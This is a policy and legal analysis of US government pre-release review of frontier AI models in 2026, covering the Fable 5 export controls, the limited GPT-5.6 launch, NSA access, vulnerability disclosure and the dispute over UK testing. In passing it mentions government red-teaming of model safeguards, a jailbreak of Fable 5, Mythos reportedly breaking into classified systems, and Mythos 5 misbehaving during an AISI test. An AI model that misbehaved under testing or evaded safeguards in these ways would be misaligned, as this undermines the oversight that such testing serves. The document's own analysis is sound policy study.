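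Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. He wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

### The request to OpenAI

The government did not order OpenAI to do anything. By late June, OpenAI staff had been previewing GPT-5.6 with government agencies for about a month, according to Newsquawk's *Trump Administration asks OpenAI to stagger release of new model*, which relays reporting by The Information. A preview could be anything from a demonstration to full testing, so the report doesn't show how closely officials had examined the model.

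Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, then asked OpenAI to limit the launch to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. On 24 June, Sam Altman discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request* cites a Politico report that OpenAI hadn't planned to restrict the model before the White House asked.

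The limited preview began on 26 June with roughly 20 customers. OpenAI gave two descriptions of the government's part in choosing them. Altman wrote in a memo to staff, quoted by The Information, that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", which would let officials turn a customer away. In public, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which might mean officials just received a list of names. The Associated Press described the customers as approved by the administration, which fits the memo better.

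OpenAI complied because it thought doing so was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks. But it wrote that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and network defenders.

CAISI did more testing during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. The public launch followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. According to Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*, Altman said that day that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but didn't list them. He added that government testing was good if the process was "understandable, fair and quick".

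Reporters wrote that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, but a White House official disputed this. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". A week earlier, Lutnick had used the word "approve" about Fable 5. Both statements can be accurate, since Fable 5 was under a formal licence requirement and GPT-5.6 never was. But OpenAI's staff had been told that officials were approving customers, so they could reasonably have thought that permission was required.

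### Testing, delay and the choice of customers

News reports often use the term government "vetting" whether officials are testing a model, asking a company to delay its release, or choosing who may use it. A company might willingly accept the testing but object to the other two.

| Model | Government testing before release | Delay or withdrawal | Who chose the first users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | US officials and AISI attacked its safeguards | Offline from 12 June to 1 July because of the directive | Anthropic, which opened it to the public |
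| Mythos 5 | Not described separately from Fable 5 | Offline from 12 June; a partial return began on 26 June | Anthropic at launch; the Commerce Department on its return |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Agencies previewed it for about a month; CAISI tested it again during the limited preview | 13 days between limited and public release, at the White House's request | OpenAI, with customer-by-customer approval according to Altman's memo |
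| GPT-6 Astra | Not described in OpenAI's pre-launch account | Several weeks, which OpenAI presents as its own decision | OpenAI, through its own access programme |

Testing is the least burdensome of the three for a developer. It takes staff time and adds some risk of a leak, but it needn't delay the launch if the company plans for it. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to it in 2024, long before anyone had used export controls against a model. A delay is more burdensome because the company loses sales and a rival may launch first.

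Choosing the customers gives officials influence over businesses that have nothing to do with AI safety. If one bank can use the best model to find flaws in its software and its competitor can't, the first bank has an advantage the government helped create. OpenAI didn't name its 20 customers, so outsiders couldn't check whether officials had chosen them for good security reasons. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, complained of "appointees in Washington deciding who's in and who's out" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

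Under the June order, trusted partners get only a head start, and the developer decides when everyone else can have the model. In the GPT-5.6 preview, only approved customers could use the model until talks with officials finished. Quartz (2026) is therefore right that this restriction went beyond the voluntary review in the order, although OpenAI agreed to it.

### The argument that access is still advisory

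Anthropic gave officials early access to Fable 5, told them the launch date and released it without anyone's permission. The government intervened only after the model was on sale and another company had reported a problem with it.

On this view, the directive had little to do with early access. Lutnick used export law, which he could have done even if CAISI had never existed. Similarly, a food agency doesn't make its voluntary inspections compulsory by recalling a contaminated product. Lutnick also withdrew the controls once Anthropic had changed its safeguards.

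Officials could add that OpenAI had its own reasons to be careful. The company believed GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of "Critical", the highest level of cyber danger in its safety framework, but admitted that its tests couldn't capture every way people might use the model. It gave that uncertainty as a reason for a phased release. In July, as officials negotiated the framework finalized in August, The Next Web's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026) reported that companies could decline to take part without penalty.

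The timing weakens this argument. The day after Anthropic had to shut off its best models, an administration official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would need to go through the administration. Altman told staff about the limited launch 12 days after the shutdown, and a source explained the request to OpenAI by saying that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. So officials described a rule to reporters and then applied it to the next model that met it, which is hard to reconcile with a one-off emergency.

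### The argument that a company can't freely refuse

The best evidence for this side comes from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. At a House hearing in July, Representative Ami Bera asked him whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the June order, according to S&P Global (2026).

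Kessler told Congress that export controls could be used against companies that don't give the government early access, which undermines the claim that the two are separate. His statement is much better evidence than an unnamed person's claim to Axios in June that the government had created a "de-facto licensing regime", because Kessler would help carry out the threat.

The threat is also quick to carry out. Harvard Law Review explains that Lutnick's directive was an "is informed" letter, in which the department privately tells one company that it needs a licence. Kessler testified that other departments, which review ordinary licences, don't necessarily review these letters. The letter to Anthropic came less than 24 hours after Amazon's call. A company planning to launch the following week would not have time to win a court case.

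RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded". It points out that without a shared standard, each company has to negotiate with the government alone. Anthropic was in an especially poor position to negotiate because the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would pay less for a company whose main product the government might switch off. OpenAI was considering a share sale too.

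These worries can affect either company's decisions even without an explicit threat. A legal analysis on Mondaq concludes that joining the June order's review may be "closer to de facto mandatory in practice", because a company that stays out risks damage to its reputation and more scrutiny on national security grounds.

Anthropic's promises show how pressure can produce voluntary access. In the letter that partly relaxed the controls, Lutnick noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. Four days later, on the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give officials expanded early access to its most capable future models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to work beside government testers, and supply computing power for the testing. Anthropic says this builds on nearly two years of cooperation,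 and it might have offered much of it anyway, but it made the promises while it needed the government's permission to sell its best products.

CAISI's position is also awkward, because it tests developers' models and belongs to the department that can restrict them. When a member of Congress pressed Kessler on whether the bureau had analysed Fable 5 itself, he replied that the Commerce Department's assessments are done elsewhere, and named CAISI. He didn't say that CAISI had recommended the controls, and Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion suggests it may not have. But developers now know that CAISI's findings could be used to restrict their models. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the directive could discourage companies from being open with the government about their models. Fear of the bureau could also push them to submit more models, in which case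 CAISI might receive every new model on time but hear less from the engineers who know what is wrong with it.

I think the critics are right about delays and customer lists, but only partly right about testing. Companies were sharing models with CAISI when they had little to fear from refusing. But I doubt OpenAI would have limited GPT-5.6 to 20 approved customers if Anthropic's models had still been on sale.

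### Releases since August

By August, the improvised reviews of June were becoming a regular process. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the White House meeting on 4 August, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the new framework. Before the meeting, people familiar with the plans told Semafor they expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. If it does, the tests have probably become routine for these companies. The text is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies also agreed to wait for the results or to let officials approve their customers.

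The best-documented launch since then is GPT-6 Astra's. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking. In tests by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a working attack. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards.

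OpenAI began the launch two days later by giving Astra to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme. It promised the model to paying ChatGPT customers and software developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

This looks much like the GPT-5.6 launch, except that OpenAI presents the delay and the choice of users as its own decisions. *Path to Astra* mentions no government request or approval. Under the rule the official described in June, a model this capable should have gone through the administration, and Altman had discussed upcoming models with the administration in late July. Perhaps OpenAI was cautious enough that officials had nothing to add, or they may have privately made requests that OpenAI had learned to anticipate.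 Altman had predicted in July that the next launch would be "much smoother", and it apparently was, but one would expect a smooth launch under either a good voluntary process or a licence that nobody contests.

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that later that month, the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month. So a company can turn down the British testers, who have no power to punish it, but there is no comparable case of a company turning down the American ones.

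It is also hard to tell how long a review takes. Only GPT-5.6 has a reasonably complete timeline, with about a month of previews before the limited launch and another 13 days before the public launch. The preview period was close to the 30-day maximum in the June order, although officials hadn't yet finished the framework. No similar dates are public for Astra or, as far as outsiders can tell, for any later model.

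No company is publicly known to have refused an American request to test an unreleased model, or to have released one while officials were asking it to wait. The closest thing to a refusal is Anthropic's decision on 12 June to keep Fable 5 on sale, which lasted less than a day.

### What would show that access had become a licence

A long record of companies waiting for the government's tests before launching models would be weak evidence that they were pressured to wait, since they might do so anyway for the findings or the good publicity. Suppose companies under no pressure would wait 80% of the time. If each decision were independent, the chance of their waiting before ten launches in a row would be about 11% (0.8¹⁰). If they would wait 95% of the time, the chance would be about 60%.

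A refusal would be much better evidence of whether access is voluntary. Suppose officials ask for two more weeks with a model, and the company releases it on schedule anyway. If the company keeps its government contracts and receives no directive, access is probably still voluntary. If the Commerce Department sends an "is informed" letter and can point to no danger except the missed review, access has become a licensing requirement in practice. The Fable 5 case falls between these two, because Anthropic refused to withdraw the model but officials cited a specific jailbreak.

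How officials treat a smaller company would also be useful evidence. Semafor noted that developers left out of the August briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in to rules they hadn't seen. If one of them released a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5 without a review, and officials did nothing, the pressure to take part would seem to depend more on a company's relationship with the White House than on what its model can do.

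Congress could learn a good deal about whether access is still voluntary, without waiting for a confrontation, by asking for a log of every reviewed model. The log would list the date officials received the model, the launch date the company had planned at that point, any request to delay the launch or drop a customer, and the actual release date. The planned date matters most, because without it a company can describe a delay that officials asked for as its own idea. None of these entries would reveal the classified threshold or the test questions. If the log showed that companies sometimes kept to their planned dates after officials had asked for more time, the White House's claim that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies" would be much more credible.

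## Which agencies and which countries see a model first

A company that gives the government early access to a model may be giving it to scientists who want to evaluate it, intelligence officers who could use it, or White House staff who help decide who gets it next. Their aims differ, so what happens to a dangerous finding can depend on which of them makes it. The order of access also became a diplomatic problem in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American testers had seen them.

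### What each American agency wants from a model

CAISI has the simplest interest because it doesn't gather intelligence and so gains nothing by keeping a flaw secret. CISA needs to know which flaws a model can find so somebody can fix them. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director coordinates policy and passes requests to companies.

The NSA is the awkward case because it both breaks into foreign networks and protects American ones. Its director, General Joshua Rudd, also leads Cyber Command, which carries out the military's hacking operations. Before taking the job, Rudd promised in written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) to keep "a strategic balance between the distinct roles".

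| Agency | Why it would want an unreleased model | What could bias its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | To measure dangerous abilities and test safeguards | It belongs to the department that promotes American business and runs export controls |
| NSA | To judge hacking ability, protect sensitive networks and spy on foreign ones | A flaw may be worth more to it unfixed |
| CISA | To help civilian agencies and infrastructure operators find and fix flaws | It may want defenders to have a powerful tool before testers have finished with it |
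| Office of the National Cyber Director | To coordinate the other agencies and deal with companies | It answers to a president who also has trade and diplomatic aims |

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the June order gives the final decision on covered models to an intelligence agency, the NSA, rather than a civilian body such as NIST. One defence of this choice is that the NSA knows more about hacking than anyone else in the government. VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) calls it the only federal agency with the skill and staff to attack top models in tests. That understates CAISI's testing record, but CAISI can't match the staff of the NSA, which has tens of thousands of people at its headquarters.

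VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and occasionally delays their release, "like a secret regulatory regime". The administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", which VandeHei doesn't name. They might just be Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, whose troubles in June were public. If there were others, the NSA has more influence over releases than any published document gives it.

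Officials have also tried to influence research that comes long before a release. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, partly because intelligence officials feared China might steal it. It is unclear whether all three companies agreed.

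### "We want access to all the models"

On 27 August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) explains that "access" could mean using a company's ordinary service, running a copy on government computers, or receiving a model for security testing. Kosiba didn't specify which, name any companies, or say whether any had shared an unreleased model, so his remark is poor evidence that the NSA was already getting every new model early.

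It does show that the agency wants models for its own work as well as for testing. Defense One cites a New York Times report that the NSA was experimentally using versions of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Kosiba said people would always check that the agency's use of AI complied with the law, but complying with surveillance law doesn't require the NSA to tell a software company about a bug.

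The Congressional Research Service expects the review under the June order to give agencies time to probe models for both offensive and defensive uses.

The NSA has strong reasons to care about defence. Senator Mark Warner said in June that Rudd had told him Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. No agency has publicly confirmed this, and Warner did not specify which systems. But if it is even roughly right, the NSA can't treat models that can hack mainly as tools for spying.

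### When a flaw is more useful unfixed

In the earlier hypothetical, a model found a flaw in the circuit-breaker software of 60 American utilities. Suppose that NSA staff, rather than CAISI, discover the flaw, and that power companies in Iran run the same software.

If the NSA tells the program's maker about the flaw, the maker will write a patch. The American utilities will install it, but so will the Iranian ones, and the NSA will lose a way into Iran's power grid. If the NSA keeps quiet, it can use the flaw, but 60 American utilities will remain exposed to anybody else who finds it. The utilities can't argue for a patch because they don't know the flaw exists.

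Whether to keep a flaw secret depends heavily on how soon somebody else will find it. If the chance is 1% a month, and each month is independent, the chance within a year is about 11% (1 − 0.99¹²). If better AI models raise the monthly chance to 10%, the yearly chance is about 72%, so a flaw that looked safe to keep secret in 2020 might be reckless to keep secret now. Anthropic's June tests give some reason to expect such an increase, since several less capable models found the same flaws as Fable 5.

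During early access, when only the NSA and the developer have the model, the NSA may be the only agency able to find certain flaws. Its spies then benefit from a longer review and fewer trusted partners, while its defenders benefit from getting the model to utilities quickly. No public evidence shows that the NSA has delayed a model to benefit its spies, but a company asked for another two weeks could not tell whether the testers needed the time or the spies wanted it.

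Secret flaws can also leak. In 2017, attackers used a leaked hacking tool, widely attributed to the NSA, to build the WannaCry and NotPetya malware, and WannaCry disrupted hospitals across Britain. *Auditing the Government’s Vulnerability Stockpile* (2024) cites both attacks as examples of the risks of a government using software flaws.

The NSA's encryption warning of 2 December is evidence in its favour. The agency urged operators to replace weak encryption, even though it breaks codes and can benefit when other people's encryption is weak. VandeHei reports that it did so sooner than even the companies had anticipated. However, the warning was about America's most sensitive networks, where the NSA has the most to lose. It might decide differently about a program used by a few dozen small utilities.

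### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" are the interests that different agencies have in a flaw. The White House published the current rules in November 2017, after critics accused the government of exploiting flaws instead of reporting them. Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* notes that the NSA runs the secretariat that oversees the process.

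An agency that finds a new, non-public flaw reports it to the secretariat, which alerts the other agencies. They consider whether to tell the software's maker or restrict the information. If they disagree, the Equities Review Board takes up the case. Its members come from civilian departments, including Commerce and Homeland Security, and from the military and intelligence agencies.

Under the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, officials should disclose a flaw unless there is "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. A decision to restrict disclosure is supposed to be temporary, and the board reconsiders it at least once a year. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017), if an agency discovers malicious activity involving a flaw under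 review, discussions start on the next business day.

The process can exclude flaws that foreign partners disclosed to the United States and flaws used in sensitive operations. Willis McDonald of Core Security accepted that allies wouldn't share secrets without such an exception, but objected that nobody outside the government has a seat on the board, even though its decisions affect companies and other countries.

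#### Does it cover flaws found by AI models?

No published document applies the process specifically to flaws that officials find with an AI model under test. The June order doesn't mention it. The 2017 rules may still apply, but how well they fit depends on who found the flaw and where:

- **NSA staff use a model to find a flaw in a company's software.** The rules cover flaws "discovered by" the government, so they probably apply. Using a new tool shouldn't change that.
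- **The developer finds the flaw and tells officials.** It is less clear that the government discovered anything. The developer can also warn the software's maker itself, unless it has promised not to.
- **The flaw is in the AI model.** A universal jailbreak might work on a Chinese company's model as well as an American one, which would make it valuable to spies. The rules date from before modern chatbots, and it isn't obvious that they cover jailbreaks.

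Confidentiality agreements complicate all these cases. Under the 2017 rules, agreements with private companies or foreign partners can restrict what the government does with a flaw, and the June order calls for nondisclosure terms to protect developers. Officials could write those terms to cover the model's design but not the flaws it finds in other companies' products. The makers of those products can't check whether officials did so, because the August framework is secret.

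The government has separately set up a clearinghouse for getting flaws fixed, as the June order required. The White House (2026) announced in July that the clearinghouse, now named Gold Eagle, had started receiving and prioritising flaws. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War helped set it up, and it works within CISA's existing platform for flaw reports, according to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*.

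Gold Eagle should help once a flaw reaches it, but the announcement doesn't require the NSA to send it anything from a model review. The announcement also doesn't explain who can see what companies submit. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) noted that, as of 29 July, the administration had published no guidance on confidentiality for these submissions. The NSA is part of the Department of War, so a cautious company might want a written promise that nobody will use its report for hacking before the patch is out.

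Developers can avoid some of the conflict by searching for flaws themselves. ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, an interview with two former US officials, one of whom advises Anthropic, describes Project Glasswing as an attempt to build a private version of the equities process. If a developer warns software makers before it gives the NSA a model, the agency has fewer flaws to keep secret. But the developer then decides whom to warn first, and its own customers may have an advantage.

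### The dispute over British access

On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, which has relaxed safeguards, to approved partners in Project Glasswing. Only Americans could use the model, and Anthropic didn't give it to AISI to test before release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time AISI had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model.

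Anthropic wrote that it was coordinating with the US government to reach more "domestic and international partners as quickly as possible". According to the Financial Times, as cited by ITPro, British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. But a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. So at the start of September, AISI still had access to OpenAI's best model but not to Anthropic's.

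On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. Kelly links the request to those three models. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

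A senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure US systems before companies shared the models with partners. The official also gave as a reason that "they're American companies", and said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". AISI's test of Astra is consistent with such a policy only if American testers had already tested it, and no published account establishes which country tested it first.

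The White House changed its mind within about three weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph of 11 October, reported that American developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the administration. Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) adds that the decision covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and followed private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. It is unclear whether AISI can now test a model at the same time as the Americans or must still wait for them to finish.

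The dispute doesn't seem to have ended AISI's work with Anthropic. On 23 October, they coordinated the release of separate reports on how Mythos 5 had misbehaved in AISI's July test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

### What each side stood to lose

Britain could easily have lost its early access, even though the White House had asked only to go first. Suppose a company wants to release a model on 1 December and American agencies use all 30 days of November. To fit in even AISI's standard tests, the company would have to start the American review in October, postpone the launch, or leave AISI out. If a competitor were about to launch, the company would probably leave AISI out.

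AISI could still test Opus 5.5 after it went on sale, but by then attackers would have it too. It couldn't test Mythos 5.1 that way, because that model never went on general sale. Britain's counterparts to the NSA may also have stood to lose access, since they confirmed in April that they had access to Mythos through AISI, according to Free Press Journal's *US' NSA Using Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*.

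The White House had a legitimate security concern. If a new model can break into American government systems, officials have good reason to fix those systems before more people get the model, and each additional group of testers adds a possible source of leaks. But keeping AISI out would do little to prevent theft from the developers. Butcher recounts that Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies' security wouldn't stop an adversarial country from stealing their models.

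The United States also had something to lose. AISI's testers had found serious weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards in 2025, and Americans use those companies' products. Export controls had already surprised allies in June by cutting off foreign access to Anthropic's best models, and a second cut-off three months later gave them another reason to doubt that they could rely on American AI.

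Anthropic and OpenAI faced more pressure from the White House than from AISI. Defying the White House could have led to another export-control letter, whereas AISI had no legal power to demand a model. British MPs now want to give it that power. If the companies withheld a model from AISI, they would still have lost its findings, and perhaps some trust among British customers.

### Sharing standards without sharing models

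The September request concerned only access. It wouldn't have stopped Britain from adopting a safety standard, reading a developer's published risk report or requiring companies that sell there to hire auditors. But if a British standard had required an AISI test before release, Anthropic would have had to break the standard or defy the White House. This is a good argument for keeping access separate from safety standards, because a dispute between two governments then does less damage to the standards.

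Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue common international safety standards. The G20 includes China and Russia. Its members could conceivably agree on how companies should report accidents, but no American president is likely to let all of them test an unreleased version of Mythos.

Friendly governments have shared early access to models, though, and two teams can learn things that one would miss. In November 2024, the American and British institutes published results from their joint pre-release test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They did the same with OpenAI's o1 the following month. In 2025, both institutes tried to break safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic.

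But these were two close allies testing with the companies' consent, and a request from the White House was enough to interrupt the arrangement in September. When American, British and Singaporean experts ran the first joint exercise for a wider network of AI institutes in 2024, they used Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights were already public, so the question of which country should see a secret model first did not arise.

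Countries without early access could still benefit from another country's access. An international standard might accept a test by any institute on an agreed list, so that Japan could rely on AISI's report without receiving the model. Japanese officials would need to know which version AISI tested, how long it had access, and whether the US government could remove anything from the report.

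## Legal authority, trade secrets and secrecy

No act of Congress requires AI companies to give officials early access to their models. CAISI's tests, the June order's review and the controls that took Fable 5 offline depend on older laws that Congress wrote for laboratories, exports or factories. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* calls the result "ad hoc legal contortions".

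### What CAISI's agreements rest on

CAISI needs very little legal authority to test a model that a company offers it. NIST's founding statute lets the agency do research with industry and sign contracts and cooperative agreements. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 directs NIST to support voluntary standards for AI. Neither law lets NIST demand a model from a company.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that is suing to see the August framework, thinks the government has overstepped. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, writes that officials set up the review "without any legislation or legal authority of any kind". This claim is too strong for testing, since an agency can accept what a company freely gives it. It applies better to officials deciding which customers may use a model, because nothing in NIST's statutes gives them that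 power.

The 2024 agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not usually legally binding. If a company signed one and then released a model without showing it to CAISI, officials could complain or end the arrangement, but they would have little basis for a lawsuit. The company would have much the same options if CAISI cancelled a test.

A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, is closer to a contract. It lets a federal laboratory accept staff, equipment and services from a partner, which would suit Anthropic's offer of engineers and computing power. Courts can enforce its confidentiality terms. In *Spectrum Sciences v. United States* (2008), the Court of Federal Claims found that the Air Force had broken a CRADA by disclosing a company's proprietary data.

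NIST's announcements don't make clear whether its current deals with developers are cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs). Even if they are, the usual remedy for breaking a contract with the government is money. A judge is unlikely to order a company to hand over a model because of a research agreement, so the confidentiality terms are probably the only part worth suing over.

### Export controls

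Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company exports sensitive goods, software or technology. The law also treats some transfers within the United States as exports, known as deemed exports. If an engineer in California gives controlled source code to a colleague who is an Indian citizen without US permanent residence, that counts as an export to India.

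Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic covered both kinds of export. Whether the letter was lawful depends on what Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein (2026) considers three answers in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* and finds the legal basis plausible.

The model's weights fit the law best, because they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer asks Fable 5 a question, so a control on weights would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, some of whom might be able to fix the problem.

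A model's individual answers might also count as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. A working attack on a computer system could be such information. That would justify controlling dangerous answers, but to justify cutting off the whole model, officials would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop those answers, which was in dispute.

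The broadest legal claim in Lutnick's letter was that any foreign use of the model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this "a considerable stretch". A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and in 2016 the Commerce Department explained that potential access alone isn't a release. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Fable 5 users see the model's answers but not its weights or code.

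Commerce could reply that foreign companies can use a model's answers to train a copy of it, a practice called distillation that Anthropic has complained about. But the regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. The possibility of distillation may likewise not be enough to make a model's answers a controlled release.

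The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But it applied the restriction to foreigners of every nationality and, as Harvard Law Review points out, didn't explain what military-intelligence use the models served. Commerce's other authority, a provision on interim controls for emerging technology, seems a better fit, though neither rule settles whether using a model is an export.

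Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents the government's case that export law has long covered intangible technology, and that if foreigners might be about to obtain a dangerous capability, officials can reasonably stop the export first and argue about the details later. This is a good defence of acting quickly, but it doesn't show that Congress gave the department this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring foreigners' remote use of controlled technology under export law, presumably because representatives saw a gap in existing law.

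The closest a court has come to the question is a lawsuit by Legion, a start-up that makes AI software for lawyers and is an Anthropic customer. *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Legion sued on 23 June and complained that losing Fable 5 "sidelines its engineers". Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which removed most of the reason for a judge to rule.

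The 2018 act would also make a future challenge harder, because it exempts export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to argue that an agency acted arbitrarily. Companies could still argue that the department exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution, but those cases are harder to win.

Officials have fairly often used letters like Lutnick's to stop sales of chip technology to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of his letter "unprecedented". The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) suggests requiring officials to show, before restricting an American closed model, that open or foreign models don't already have the same capability. If Anthropic's later tests are right,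 the case against Fable 5 would have failed under that rule, since several weaker models found the same flaws.

Export controls don't authorize anyone to demand a model for testing. They can stop a developer from serving foreigners, and they stopped Anthropic from serving anyone only because it couldn't tell which users were foreign. By September it was able to restrict Mythos 5.1 to a short list of American partners. A company that could check every customer's nationality could keep selling to Americans under an identical letter, though it would lose its foreign revenue and the work of its foreign staff.

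### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 so the government could get what it needed for the Korean War. The Act is probably the best existing legal authority for making a company share information about a model.

Under section 705, the president can demand reports, inspect records and property, and take sworn testimony when necessary to carry out the act, including to study whether American industry can support national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses can face a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

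President Biden used the act in his October 2023 executive order to require companies training models with more than 10²⁶ calculations to report their plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order.

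Biden required companies to provide information about their models, but not the models themselves. Whether section 705 allows the government to demand the models is untested. A government lawyer could argue that a model is property and that testing it is an inspection. A company could answer that Congress had in mind factory visits, not running an unreleased product for a month. The Supreme Court has been wary of agencies that find sweeping new powers in old statutes, as in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), so the company's narrower reading has a good chance of prevailing.

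The act is less useful for delaying a release. Another part lets the president put the government's orders ahead of other customers' and allocate materials and services for national defence. But to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and critical. Anyone with the weights can copy them, so a model isn't scarce in the ordinary sense, although the chips that run it are.

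Revoking Biden's order didn't change the statute, so any president could still order new reports while the statute remains in force. Congress has to renew most of it periodically.

### A company's secrets in government files

A developer that shares an unreleased model with the government might reveal the model's size, its weaknesses and what its safeguards are designed to detect. Three bodies of law protect this information, but they mostly restrict disclosure. None of them clearly prevents the agency that receives the information from using it, so a company worried that the NSA will use its model for spying needs a contract that restricts such use.

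The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority. An employee who does so can be imprisoned for up to a year and must be removed from the job. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that a company can't sue under the act, but a company that learns in time that an agency plans an unlawful disclosure can ask a court to block it. The act doesn't clearly cover outside contractors, so if CAISI brings in a university laboratory to help with a test, the laboratory's promise of confidentiality matters more.

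The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone, including a rival developer or a journalist, request federal records. Its fourth exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from outside the government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. An unreleased model's design should easily meet that test.

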